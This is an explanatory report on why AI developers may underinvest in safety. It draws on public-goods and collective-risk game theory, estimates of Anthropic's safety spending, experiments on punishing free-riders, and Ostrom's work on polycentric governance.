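# How AI developers could be held to safety spending: local sanctions, clubs and global bodies

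## Why would AI developers spend too little on safety?

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer uses to make its systems less dangerous. It covers testing before a release, research into why models misbehave, protecting models against theft, and forgoing revenue while a finished product is still being tested. The companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still mostly decide for themselves how much of this to do. Each pays for its own safety work, but much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors.

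Economists have long explained why people tend to contribute too little when each pays for their own contribution but everyone shares the benefit. Game theorists have quantified this problem, mostly with models of climate change, in which countries pay for their own emission cuts and share the resulting climate.

### Who gets the benefit

A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. A public good is neither. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies these definitions to AI. A lower chance of catastrophe is the clearest public good, because no developer can keep the benefit of an avoided disaster to itself. Safety knowledge is almost as clear a case. A published method for testing a model is as useful to a rival as to the laboratory that paid for it, although intellectual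 property can restrict its use for a time, and governments may want to withhold safety tools that also make systems more capable. But the inputs to safety work, which are chips, research funds and specialists, are both rivalrous and excludable. A chip running a safety test, for example, can't be used to train the next model at the same time.

Public trust is also somewhat like a public good. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. A scandal at one company presumably drives away some of the careful companies' customers too.

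Other returns on safety spending go to the company that pays for it. A reliable model sells better, and a company whose product does less damage faces fewer lawsuits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Companies need no outside pressure to spend on this kind of safety, at least up to the point where it stops paying for itself.

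Free-riding means enjoying the shared benefits of safety work without helping to pay for them; it doesn't apply to the private benefits. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies, countries and research institutions all to be tempted to free-ride. A single piece of work often has both private and shared benefits. The developer then weighs the full cost against only its own share of the benefits, so it stops spending too early.

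The size of that private share depends on whether companies bear the consequences of the harm they cause. Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure in which companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is a system that lets people create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, none of which appears in the developer's accounts. Courts could in principle make the developer compensate the victim. But the companies that train the model, build an application on it and deploy that application all contribute to the outcome, as does the user, and Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether existing liability law can determine what each owes.

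The theory allows for an exception when at least one member of a group has enough at stake, and enough resources, to provide the good whatever the others do. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might be in this position on AI safety, setting and enforcing standards for their own reasons and benefiting everyone else as a result. They add that powers acting alone may also cause more racing, which would reduce the benefit.

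### The dilemma in numbers

The collective-risk dilemma is a game in which a group with fewer than a required number of contributors loses, with some probability, what it has. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, analysed how behaviour in this game evolves in a population. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, added punishment, and their numbers also work well for the version without it.

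Four players each start with an endowment of 1, and each can contribute 0.1 or nothing. If three or more contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, everyone, including those who contributed, loses what they have left with probability r. Here r is the perceived risk, the probability that the players themselves assign to disaster, which can differ from the actual probability.

In symbols, with endowment b and contribution c, a free-rider expects b when the group reaches its target and (1 − r)b when it does not. A contributor expects the same amounts minus c. What a player should do then depends on the other three:

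| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0.9 − r | 1 − r | Free-ride |
| Two | 0.9 | 1 − r | Contribute if r is above 0.1 |
| Three | 0.9 | 1 | Free-ride |

If fewer than two other players contribute, the group misses the target and the player's contribution is wasted. If three others contribute, the group is already safe. The player's own 0.1 decides the outcome only when exactly two others contribute. Contributing then leaves the player with a certain 0.9, while keeping the money gives an expected 1 − r, where r is the perceived risk. Even then, keeping the money is better at a perceived risk of 5% (0.95 against 0.9), but contributing is much better at 30% (0.9 against 0.7).

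Two kinds of outcome are therefore stable once r exceeds 0.1. Either nobody contributes, or exactly three players contribute and the fourth free-rides. The second outcome gives the group a higher total payoff, 3.7 against 4(1 − r), whenever r exceeds 0.075. But if nobody is contributing, players who change their choices one at a time have no incentive to move towards it, because the first two contributions would achieve nothing. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* treats both this danger of cooperating in vain and the temptation to free-ride as basic features of the game.

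Players seldom know in advance what the others will do. If p is the probability that exactly two of the other three contribute, contributing is worthwhile under the formulas only when p times the perceived risk, r, exceeds 0.1. If each of the others contributes with a probability of one half, p is 0.375, and contributing is worthwhile only if the risk looks greater than about 27%. If each contributes with a probability of only one fifth, p falls below 0.1 and contributing isn't worthwhile at any level of risk, so distrust of the others can deter contributions as much as complacency about the danger.

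The risk itself may also be unknown, and learning it costs money. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) models this case. In its game, the risk r takes a new random value between 0 and 1 in every round, and some players pay to learn it, then contribute only if it reaches their personal threshold. AI developers are in a worse position than these players. They can pay for tests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harm, so the tests provide only partial evidence about r.

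### What a race adds

The free-rider in the game gains only the 0.1 it saves, but in a market it can also take customers from the companies that stopped to test. Bengio and colleagues judge that a developer that delays a release risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They see the same pressure on governments, which may hesitate to slow their own industry if other countries don't slow theirs.

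The table shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose a cautious developer loses customers worth 0.2 in addition to its contribution of 0.1. The decisive player now compares 0.7 with 1 − r and contributes only if the perceived risk exceeds 30%, three times the earlier figure. If the lost customers go to the free-rider, its payoff also rises, and the perceived risk must be even higher for the decisive player to contribute. Formal models of AI races include trade-offs like this one.

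Safety research can slow a laboratory's capability research by taking computing power, or compute, away from it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. In his baseline, capability research gets 50% of the compute, and its pace varies with the square root of the amount it gets. Moving ten percentage points from capability to safety would then slow capability research by about 11%. The laboratory can avoid this delay by taking the compute from its customers instead, but then it provides them with fewer services. Gan caps any delay at 12 months to represent the risk that a rival might overtake the laboratory.

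In a draft prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Amodei had by then publicly called for slower development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the version that Anthropic later filed publicly as meaning that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That is one commentator's reading, but it matches the best choice in the table for a player who expects to be the only contributor.

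### A market that rewards safety

Competition does not always push safety down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation damages the agency's reputation, and more safety training makes such accidents rarer.

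The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, can add safety training of its own, and competes for customers. In the solution, an agency tops up the provider's training to a target level of (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)). Here b is the cost penalty from imperfect safety training, λ is the price of training data, β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents, and A measures how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs.

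The result depends on A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are mostly a transfer between agencies. The formula for the level that would maximise the industry's profits therefore has a smaller A, and the agencies set their target above that level. With four agencies, a substitutability of 0.5 between their services (on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put the agencies' target about 41% above the industry's optimum.

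This is a counter-example to the idea that competition must erode safety, but a limited one. With the same numbers, the target is about 6% below the level that is best for firms and consumers together, and that measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. The provider may invest too little, because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer but it recovers only a share of that value in separate negotiations. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group, but each bargains alone, so they never make the extra payment. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

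He also leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and assumes that the cost of accidents falls on the downstream firms. He therefore explains only why market forces produce the kind of safety that customers notice. When OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, they occupy the same place in the supply chain as his provider, which is where he finds the risk of underinvestment.

### What developers actually spend

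There is little evidence on how much developers actually spend on safety. Anthropic has published figures for one sample week in July 2026, when safety received 6% of the compute used for AI research and development and 12% of the compute used for the part of that research driven by AI systems. The Indian Express, which reported these shares, also noted that the company's draft prospectus covered its 2025 accounts in detail but included no figure for spending on safety research. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

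Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that $5.93 billion would be about $360 million in six months. This figure excludes salaries, and it is only right if a single week was typical and the two categories match, neither of which is certain. Anthropic's spending is also rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, more than in the entire preceding half-year.

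Pledges on safety spending are easier to find than records of actual spending. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent systems under control. Because the pledge covers only that compute, it becomes a smaller share of the total with every new data centre. Gan also cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic is far below a third if its sample week is representative. Gan's own baseline of 5% of all compute for safety is an assumption of his model, not a measurement.

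Other estimates count people or papers. The columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles of the laboratories' publications and used a language model to estimate whether each one concerned safety. The version on the forum LessWrong, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with the other two leading companies, because an entry in an index of papers is not the same as a post on a company's front page. Titles are a weak proxy for spending in any case, because a company that publishes its safety work and keeps its capability work secret will have a higher share of safety titles even if its spending does not change.

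Safety spending would be hard to measure even if developers opened their books. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so an accountant could record the same project as either safety or capabilities spending. Delay may be the most expensive form of safety investment, but it has no budget line. Anthropic disclosed in its public filing of 26 October that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, 2026). The 6% figure would not reflect that decision.

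A low share of spending on safety also does not prove that developers spend too little, because that depends on how much more spending would reduce the risk. In one scenario Gan calculates, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. Early safety work lowers it to 51%, but customers receive 11.5% less service than they otherwise would have during the period of rapid progress. With a starting risk of 25%, the chance falls to 14%. These are large reductions, but they follow from risk judgements that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For now, the case that developers spend too little is based far more on their incentives than on their spending figures.

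### Making free-riders pay

If every free-rider is fined more than 0.1, contributing becomes the better choice in all three rows of the table, whatever the others do and however small the risk looks. But someone has to impose the fine, and that also costs money.

In peer punishment, individuals pay to fine a free-rider directly, after seeing what that person did. A developer would be doing something similar if it ended a profitable partnership with a reckless rival. In pool punishment, individuals pay in advance into an institution that fines free-riders, as citizens pay for a police force before anyone has committed a crime. Under both methods, some people may become second-order free-riders, who contribute to the shared good but leave others to pay for punishment. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore treat the sanctioning institution as a public good too. It needs a minimum number of paying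 supporters before it can fine anyone, and if too few people pay, those who did have wasted their money.

Developers and governments could organise such sanctions in three ways. With local sanctions, the members of a group create their own body, which fines only members of that group. A club discourages staying out by reserving certain benefits for its members or penalising outsiders. A global body covers all developers, and it works only if enough of them, or enough of their governments, fund it.

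## What do experiments on punishing free-riders show?

Anyone who pays to fine a free-rider bears the cost alone but shares the benefit with the whole group. A player who cares only about money, and who won't meet the free-rider again, should therefore never punish. If all players reason this way, nobody expects to be fined, so nobody contributes. Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have tested this prediction by having volunteers play for real money.

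Most experiments on punishing free-riders use the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members, whatever each put in. Each contribution returns less to the contributor than they gave, but more to the group as a whole. Unlike the collective-risk dilemma, this game has no target and no disaster, so every contribution helps a little.

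### Will people pay to punish?

Yamagishi ran one of the earliest tests, in 1986, using a form of pool punishment. Players in groups of four could pay into a separate fund, which the experimenter used to fine whoever had contributed least to the pot. People did pay into the fund, and strong fines raised contributions to the pot. Players who distrusted others contributed little to the pot when there was no fund, but they were the most willing to pay for one.

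*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports experiments with a shared resource that users can exhaust, as fishing fleets can exhaust a fishery. Some groups could only talk, some could only sanction one another, and some talked once and could then sanction repeatedly. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that communication alone reduced overuse and raised joint earnings, although in theory talk should change nothing because nobody can enforce a promise. Sanctions alone did much less good, since players spent most of what they gained on fining each other. A single discussion followed by the chance to sanction worked far better.

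Most later experiments follow the design in Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2000. In their experiment, 112 students played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor 0.6 tokens and returned 1.6 to the group. Each player earned 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everybody contributed everything.

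The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had contributed and could then give one another up to ten punishment points. Each point destroyed 10% of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a newly drawn group every round. Their average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

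| | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In stable groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and fell as soon as the experimenters removed it. Many players must therefore have expected punishment for free-riding before they saw any.

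The players mostly punished low contributors. In the stable groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to wipe out about two thirds of that player's earnings for the round. In 89% of cases, punished players who had kept some tokens back gave more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

Self-interest could explain some of this, because a punisher in a stable group benefits later if the free-rider starts contributing more. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two extra sessions in which no two players ever met twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the randomly changing groups, and players still paid to punish in the final round, when they could gain nothing from it. A separate questionnaire suggested that anger was a motive. People asked to imagine a free-rider among generous contributors rated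 their anger at 5.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published a second experiment in which players never met twice. It used a simpler price for punishment, with one unit paid by the punisher taking three from the target, and many later experiments adopted this ratio.

A minority of punishers can change the result for everyone because participants differ in how willing they are to cooperate. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of participants in such games are purely selfish, while around half are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Without punishment, conditional cooperators can respond to a free-rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other contributors and leads them to cut back too. Punishment lets them target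 the free-rider alone.

### What the fines cost

Higher contributions do not necessarily make a group richer, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it. Stable groups with punishment overtook those without it in the fourth round, but changing groups needed nine rounds to do so. By the tenth, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% in the stable groups and 10% in the changing groups.

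An example with their numbers shows why this takes time. Suppose three players each contribute 17 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The free-rider earns 40.4 tokens, against 30.2 if it had also contributed 17. Three punishment points take away 12.1 tokens, leaving it with 28.3, less than it would have earned by contributing. If one player assigns all three points, that player spends 4 tokens, so the punishment costs the group 16.1 in total. Each additional token contributed raises the group's earnings by 0.6. Suppose the free-rider then contributes 4.6 tokens more, the average response in the stable groups. The group gains 2.8 tokens a round and needs about six rounds to recover its loss, or fewer if the punishment also deters others.

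In 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested how the length of a game changes the effects of punishment. Players stayed in the same groups of three for either ten or fifty rounds, and each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Punishment raised contributions in both versions, but it lowered net earnings in the short games and raised them in the long ones. In the long games, players came to contribute nearly everything, and once nobody free-rode, the threat of punishment cost almost nothing to maintain.

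The early losses still matter in practice because a group that judged its sanctions after three rounds would abolish them, even if they would have produced a net gain by the tenth.

### Punishing the wrong people

People can also punish those who contribute. Fehr and Gächter already saw a little of this: players who gave more than the others' average received some punishment points, though the number did not rise with how much more they gave. Answers to a post-game questionnaire suggested several reasons, including error, a wish to earn more than the others, and free-riders' revenge on contributors they blamed for earlier fines.

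In 2008 Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter showed that such antisocial punishment varies greatly between societies. They ran the same game with students in 16 cities, again in groups of four and with each unit spent on punishment taking three from the person punished. Players everywhere punished free-riders. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, they seldom punished contributors, and contributions were high. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they punished contributors heavily, and the chance to punish did little for cooperation. Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. This is a correlation across a small number of places, but the results show that the same design can succeed with one population and fail with another.

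Punished players may also retaliate, which many early experiments made difficult. Fehr and Gächter told players only the total punishment they had received, not who had imposed it, and shuffled the order of the others on the screen each round. A punished player could punish others in return but could not reliably target the punisher. In 2008, Nikiforakis added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could punish back, and many did. Contributors then became less willing to punish free-riders, contributions fell over time, and groups earned less than they would have without punishment.

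The anonymity that a computer network easily provides is hard to arrange between companies or governments. A sanctioning body can give individual punishers some protection because the fine comes from the body as a whole.

### Fines that nobody chooses to impose

Automatic fines avoid both antisocial punishment and targeted revenge. Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested them in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size in collective-risk climate dilemmas* (2016), using a game in which groups contributed money to avert a possible disaster. The players were 720 students in Wenzhou, China, who played ten rounds in groups of two, five or ten. Each student started with 20 units of money and could contribute 0, 1 or 2 units a round. A group reached its target if its contributions averaged 10 units per member over the game. If it fell short, every member lost their remaining savings with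 a probability of one half.

In each round, anyone who contributed nothing had a fixed probability p of being fined 3 units. Each fine also cost 1 unit to administer, which all the members shared. In a group of five, a player who contributed nothing could therefore expect to lose 3p to the fine and p/5 to its share of the administrative cost. Contributing 1 unit cost less whenever p exceeded 5/16, or about 31%, even for a player who cared nothing about the target.

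The students needed a much higher probability of a fine than this. Without fines, contributions averaged 7.6 units in pairs, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten, and only about a tenth of the groups of five reached the target. Low fine probabilities raised contributions, but usually not by enough to reach it, and the success rate in groups of five improved markedly only when p was above about 80%. When every free-rider was fined, contributions averaged slightly more than 10 in groups of five and ten, and all the groups of ten succeeded. However, only 16 groups of ten took part, spread across several values of p.

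Jiang and colleagues also asked students, each time they contributed nothing, whether they expected a fine. The students expected one less often than they should have, given the true probability. This suggests that people discount uncertain enforcement, but it exaggerates how much, because students who expected a fine were more likely to contribute, and those who contributed were not asked.

A target makes weak enforcement especially wasteful. In an ordinary public goods game, a fine that raises contributions from 5 to 8 units creates some benefit. In this game, a group that misses the target faces the same risk of disaster whether its members average 5 units or 8, but they have less money left if they average 8. Generous players also responded to the fines, giving 2 units less often as fines became more likely. In groups of ten with certain fines, 87% of players gave exactly 1 unit, the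 smallest amount that avoided a fine. If everyone gave that amount, the group would just reach the target. A rule that set the minimum too low might have held contributions below the target.

### Choosing between institutions

In most of this work, the experimenters imposed the rules. But in 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose each round between a community that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Most players started in the community without sanctions. Contributions and earnings were higher in the community with sanctions, according to a review by Pedrazzini and colleagues, and almost all the players eventually moved there.

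This is encouraging for local institutions, because a group that sanctions well can attract members without forcing anyone to join. But the players could watch both communities operate and switch freely between them. If they had been required to vote once, in advance, they might well have rejected the arrangement they later preferred.

Whichever system a group chooses, some contributors may leave others to pay for it. Sigmund and colleagues modelled this second-order free-riding in 2010. Players can join a joint project or stay out for a small, safe income. Those who join either contribute or free-ride. Contributors can also punish other players directly or pay a fee into a punishment pool. Players tend to copy those who earn more, so profitable behaviour spreads.

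When everyone in a group contributes, a peer punisher has nobody to punish and earns the same amount, P, as any other contributor, while a pool punisher has already paid a fee, G, and earns P − G. Contributors who skip the fee do better than pool punishers, so others copy them until the pool is too small to deter anyone and free-riding returns. Peer punishment therefore does better than pool punishment in this version of the model.

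The result reverses if punishers also fine contributors who do not help to punish. Anyone can see who has skipped the pool's fee, even when there are no free-riders, and a fine larger than G makes paying the fee the better choice. Peer punishers cannot enforce support this way, because when nobody free-rides, a contributor who would refuse to punish looks the same as one who would punish. The pool is then more stable than peer punishment, but its members keep paying G even when there is nobody to punish.

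Experiments have largely supported this prediction. In 2012, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski let players choose between peer and pool punishment. Most chose the pool when it also fined second-order free-riders, even though it charged them when there was nobody to punish. De Silva, Bednarik and Sigmund ran 50 rounds with 18 larger groups of 12 to 14 players. Pool punishment again took hold only when it covered second-order free-riders, although peer punishment was more durable than the model implied. A sanctioning body that relies on voluntary fees therefore needs a way to make its supporters pay.

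Cost also affects which kind of punishment groups choose. In a 2015 study, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran let groups choose between informal sanctions, which members imposed on one another, and a formal scheme whose penalties the group set by vote. The formal scheme was popular and efficient when it was free to set up, but informal sanctions were more popular and more efficient when the scheme carried a fixed charge. Real courts, inspectors and auditors have fixed costs, so a small group may reasonably prefer to rely on its members. A larger group can split the same cost among more people.

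### Fourteen features at once

These experiments differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. For example, Fehr and Gächter's players could not talk, while those of Ostrom and colleagues sometimes could, and the two teams used different games and prices. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, addressed this by varying 14 features at once. They recruited 7,100 people online and covered 360 conditions, with groups of 2 to 20 players and games of 1 to 30 rounds. They ran each setting with and without peer punishment, keeping everything else the same.

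They measured welfare with what they call normalised efficiency:

(actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

A value of 0 means the group earned only as much as a group in which everyone free-rides, and a value of 1 means it earned as much as a group in which everyone contributes fully and nobody spends money on punishment. The value can be negative if a group fines heavily and contributes little.

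In the first wave, which tested 320 conditions once each, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. The second wave tested 40 new conditions 8 to 12 times each. Contributions rose from 74% to 82% and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect on efficiency varied widely between settings in the second wave, from a fall from 0.72 to 0.40 in one to a rise from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. These two extremes exaggerate the true spread because the estimates are noisy, but statistical tests indicated that the variation was not due to chance alone.

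Alsobay and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict how well groups in the second wave would do with punishment, given the setting and their results without punishment. To see which features mattered, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

Communication mattered most by a wide margin. Shuffling the values of that variable raised the prediction error by 60%, and the model consistently predicted better results with punishment when players could chat. The experiment does not show why, but players may have used the chat to agree on what everyone owed or to avoid several people fining the same offender. The finding fits the much earlier result that sanctions worked best after a discussion.

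The option to reward others also helped consistently, but it mattered much less. Shuffling it raised the error by 4.6%. A higher return on contributions helped slightly.

Several other features helped or hurt depending on the setting. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate, and less effective if they could see one another's earnings. Players who see free-riders or non-punishers doing well may lose the will to enforce the rules or find it easier to retaliate.

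The effect of punishment also depended on where the money started. In some games it began in the common pot and players chose what to withdraw, rather than what to pay in. The financial incentives were the same, but starting with the money in the pot made punishment more effective when players could choose any amount and less effective when they had to contribute everything or nothing.

Experimenters have studied the ratio of fine to cost closely, but shuffling its values made almost no difference to the model's predictions. Alsobay and colleagues warn that the model may have fitted quirks of the first wave here. The experiment also did not include extreme prices. Players paid between 1 and 4 coins for a unit of punishment, and each coin spent removed between 1 and 4 coins from the target.

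The finding on game length is hard to reconcile with that of Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), whose groups gained from punishment over fifty rounds even though they could not talk. Thirty rounds may be too few for silent groups to recover their early losses, or laboratory groups may settle down in a way that online groups do not. Until someone runs long games that are identical except for whether players can communicate, time alone is a weaker argument for punishment than the 2008 result suggested.

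The new study also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on intuition. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the same second-wave results. The academics' average forecast explained about 2% of the variation and the public's about 5%, while the model explained 53%. None of the 553 people predicted the results better than the model. However, the test covered only 20 pairs of conditions, and the model's lead over the academics' average just fell short of statistical significance.

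### Individuals playing for small stakes

The participants were mostly students or online workers who made decisions on their own behalf. Fehr and Gächter's participants earned an average of $34 for about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. Jiang and colleagues' students earned 32 yuan on average. Someone who gives up a few dollars to punish an irritating stranger may not risk a job or a valuable contract to do the same.

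Companies also make decisions through groups of people. Kamei and Tabero (2021) compared teams with individuals in a repeated public goods game with sanctions and found that teams sustained cooperation better. Teams used punishment more effectively, and when they could vote on a formal scheme, they more often chose fines large enough to deter free-riding. If the result extends to organisations, experiments on individuals may understate how effective sanctions can be. But laboratory teams have no shareholders and do not compete for customers.

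Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but finds little ethnographic or historical evidence that it does so elsewhere. He argues that the institutions people develop for themselves typically avoid costly punishment by keeping members dealing with one another indefinitely and using sanctions that are easy to impose. Elinor Ostrom's field studies describe many such arrangements. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence that people are willing to enforce a rule than that lasting institutions rely on fines that are costly to impose.

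### When does punishment leave a group better off?

Punishment raises contributions under fairly modest conditions. Players must see who contributed what, enough of them must be willing to punish, and most fines must go to low contributors. The effect shrinks or disappears where players often punish contributors, as in some of the 16 cities, or can take revenge on punishers. If the group also has to reach a target, the fine must be close to certain.

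Making people better off is harder. In the 2025 study, normalised efficiency would equal the share of money that players contributed if nobody spent anything on fines or rewards. The first-wave groups without punishment came close to this, contributing 73% on average with an efficiency of 0.71. The groups with punishment contributed 80%, but their efficiency was only 0.63. Punishment therefore used up about 0.17, or a sixth of everything that full cooperation could have added, to gain 0.07 from higher contributions. Rewards also affect these figures a little, but the fines would have had to cost less than half as much to break even.

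Punishment can raise earnings more in groups that have more free-riding to remove. The online players already contributed 73% without punishment, so even perfect deterrence could have added only 27 percentage points. Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, by contrast, contributed 16% in the last round without punishment and 91% with it. If nobody had been fined in that round, the higher contributions would have raised earnings by about 41%. Earnings actually rose by about 20%, so fines still used up roughly half of the benefit after ten rounds.

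The other way is to fine less often without weakening the threat. Groups did this when they had agreed beforehand on what each member owed, or had played together long enough for nearly everyone to comply. A pool can also deter free-riders without fining anyone, but its members pay a fee every round, which adds to the cost.

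## What is polycentric governance, and where has it worked?

In polycentric governance, many partly independent bodies at several levels make and enforce rules. For example, a town council, a regional water board and a national regulator might all deal with the same river. In the experiments on punishment, groups had at most 20 members, and the experimenter usually supplied the rules. Outside those experiments, people have to write their own rules, pay to enforce them and cope with neighbouring groups whose actions affect them. Political scientists have studied how people do this since the 1960s, first in American cities and later in villages, fisheries and climate policy.

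### One government or many?

In the 1950s many scholars thought that American cities had too many governments. Municipalities, counties and special districts overlapped and duplicated one another's work, and the usual proposal was to merge them. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren objected in a 1961 article, which Ostrom reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991). They called such an area polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. Whether those centres also worked together as a system had to be checked case by case. They might compete, sign contracts with one another or take their disputes to court.

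The argument depends on how large an area each service or problem affects. A playground mostly benefits one neighbourhood, while smog spreads across city limits. Pasadena suffered badly from smog but was too small to control the air over southern California, so counties set up pollution control districts, and the state government gradually took on more of the work. A single metropolitan government, which the three authors call "Gargantua", would suit managing harbours and importing water, but it might take two or three years to improve a street. People now have a similar argument about whether to centralise AI governance.

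One answer to the charge of duplication is that a city can choose a service without producing it. After Lakewood became a city in 1954, it and other new cities bought services from Los Angeles County. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its support staff, at a set price. A small city could decide how much policing it wanted without running a police force, and it could look for another supplier if the county did badly.

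Costs that cross boundaries are harder to deal with. A town that enforces pollution rules puts its own firms at a disadvantage, so each town excuses its inaction by pointing to its neighbours. Contracts alone may not stop this free-riding between centres. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren's original account of polycentric governance therefore includes some compulsion from above. They conclude that the system needs a way to make binding decisions in such cases, with sanctions if necessary. Southern California's water suppliers used the state courts for this when several of them pumped from the same underground basins.

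### Rules that users enforce themselves

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and collaborator, began her career by studying one of those overused basins. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without exhausting them. According to the standard theory, preventing overuse required government rules or private ownership. She drew eight design principles from what the lasting arrangements had in common, and five of them bear directly on enforcement.

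The first is clear boundaries. Everyone must know what the shared resource is and who may use it, or nobody can tell who is breaking the rules. The second is monitoring by the users themselves or by people who answer to them. Some communities take turns monitoring, and others jointly hire someone to do it.

Sanctions are graduated, so a first offence brings a small fine and repeated offences bring larger ones. Pedrazzini and colleagues explain that people often break rules because of an extreme event, and the neighbours who must punish them know the same could happen to them. The fourth principle, inexpensive conflict resolution, gives the accused a chance to explain. The last principle applies to larger systems, where small groups run their own affairs within bigger bodies that handle issues crossing group boundaries.

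For a single fine to deter free-riding, it must exceed what the free-rider saves. A smaller first fine can still help, because it shows the offender that someone is watching, carries the threat of a larger fine next time, and reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones obeying. Elinor Ostrom thought this reassurance was crucial, because people more readily accept a short-term sacrifice when they believe that most others are doing the same.

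The Swiss village of Törbel is one of her cases. In 1483 the villagers formed an association to regulate their communal land. It could decide whether a stranger who bought property in the village could use the communal land. A household could send only as many cows to the summer meadow as it could feed through the winter, so it gained nothing by buying extra animals in spring. The association elected officials to check that households kept to this limit and to fine offenders. According to Ostrom, the official responsible could keep half of each fine.

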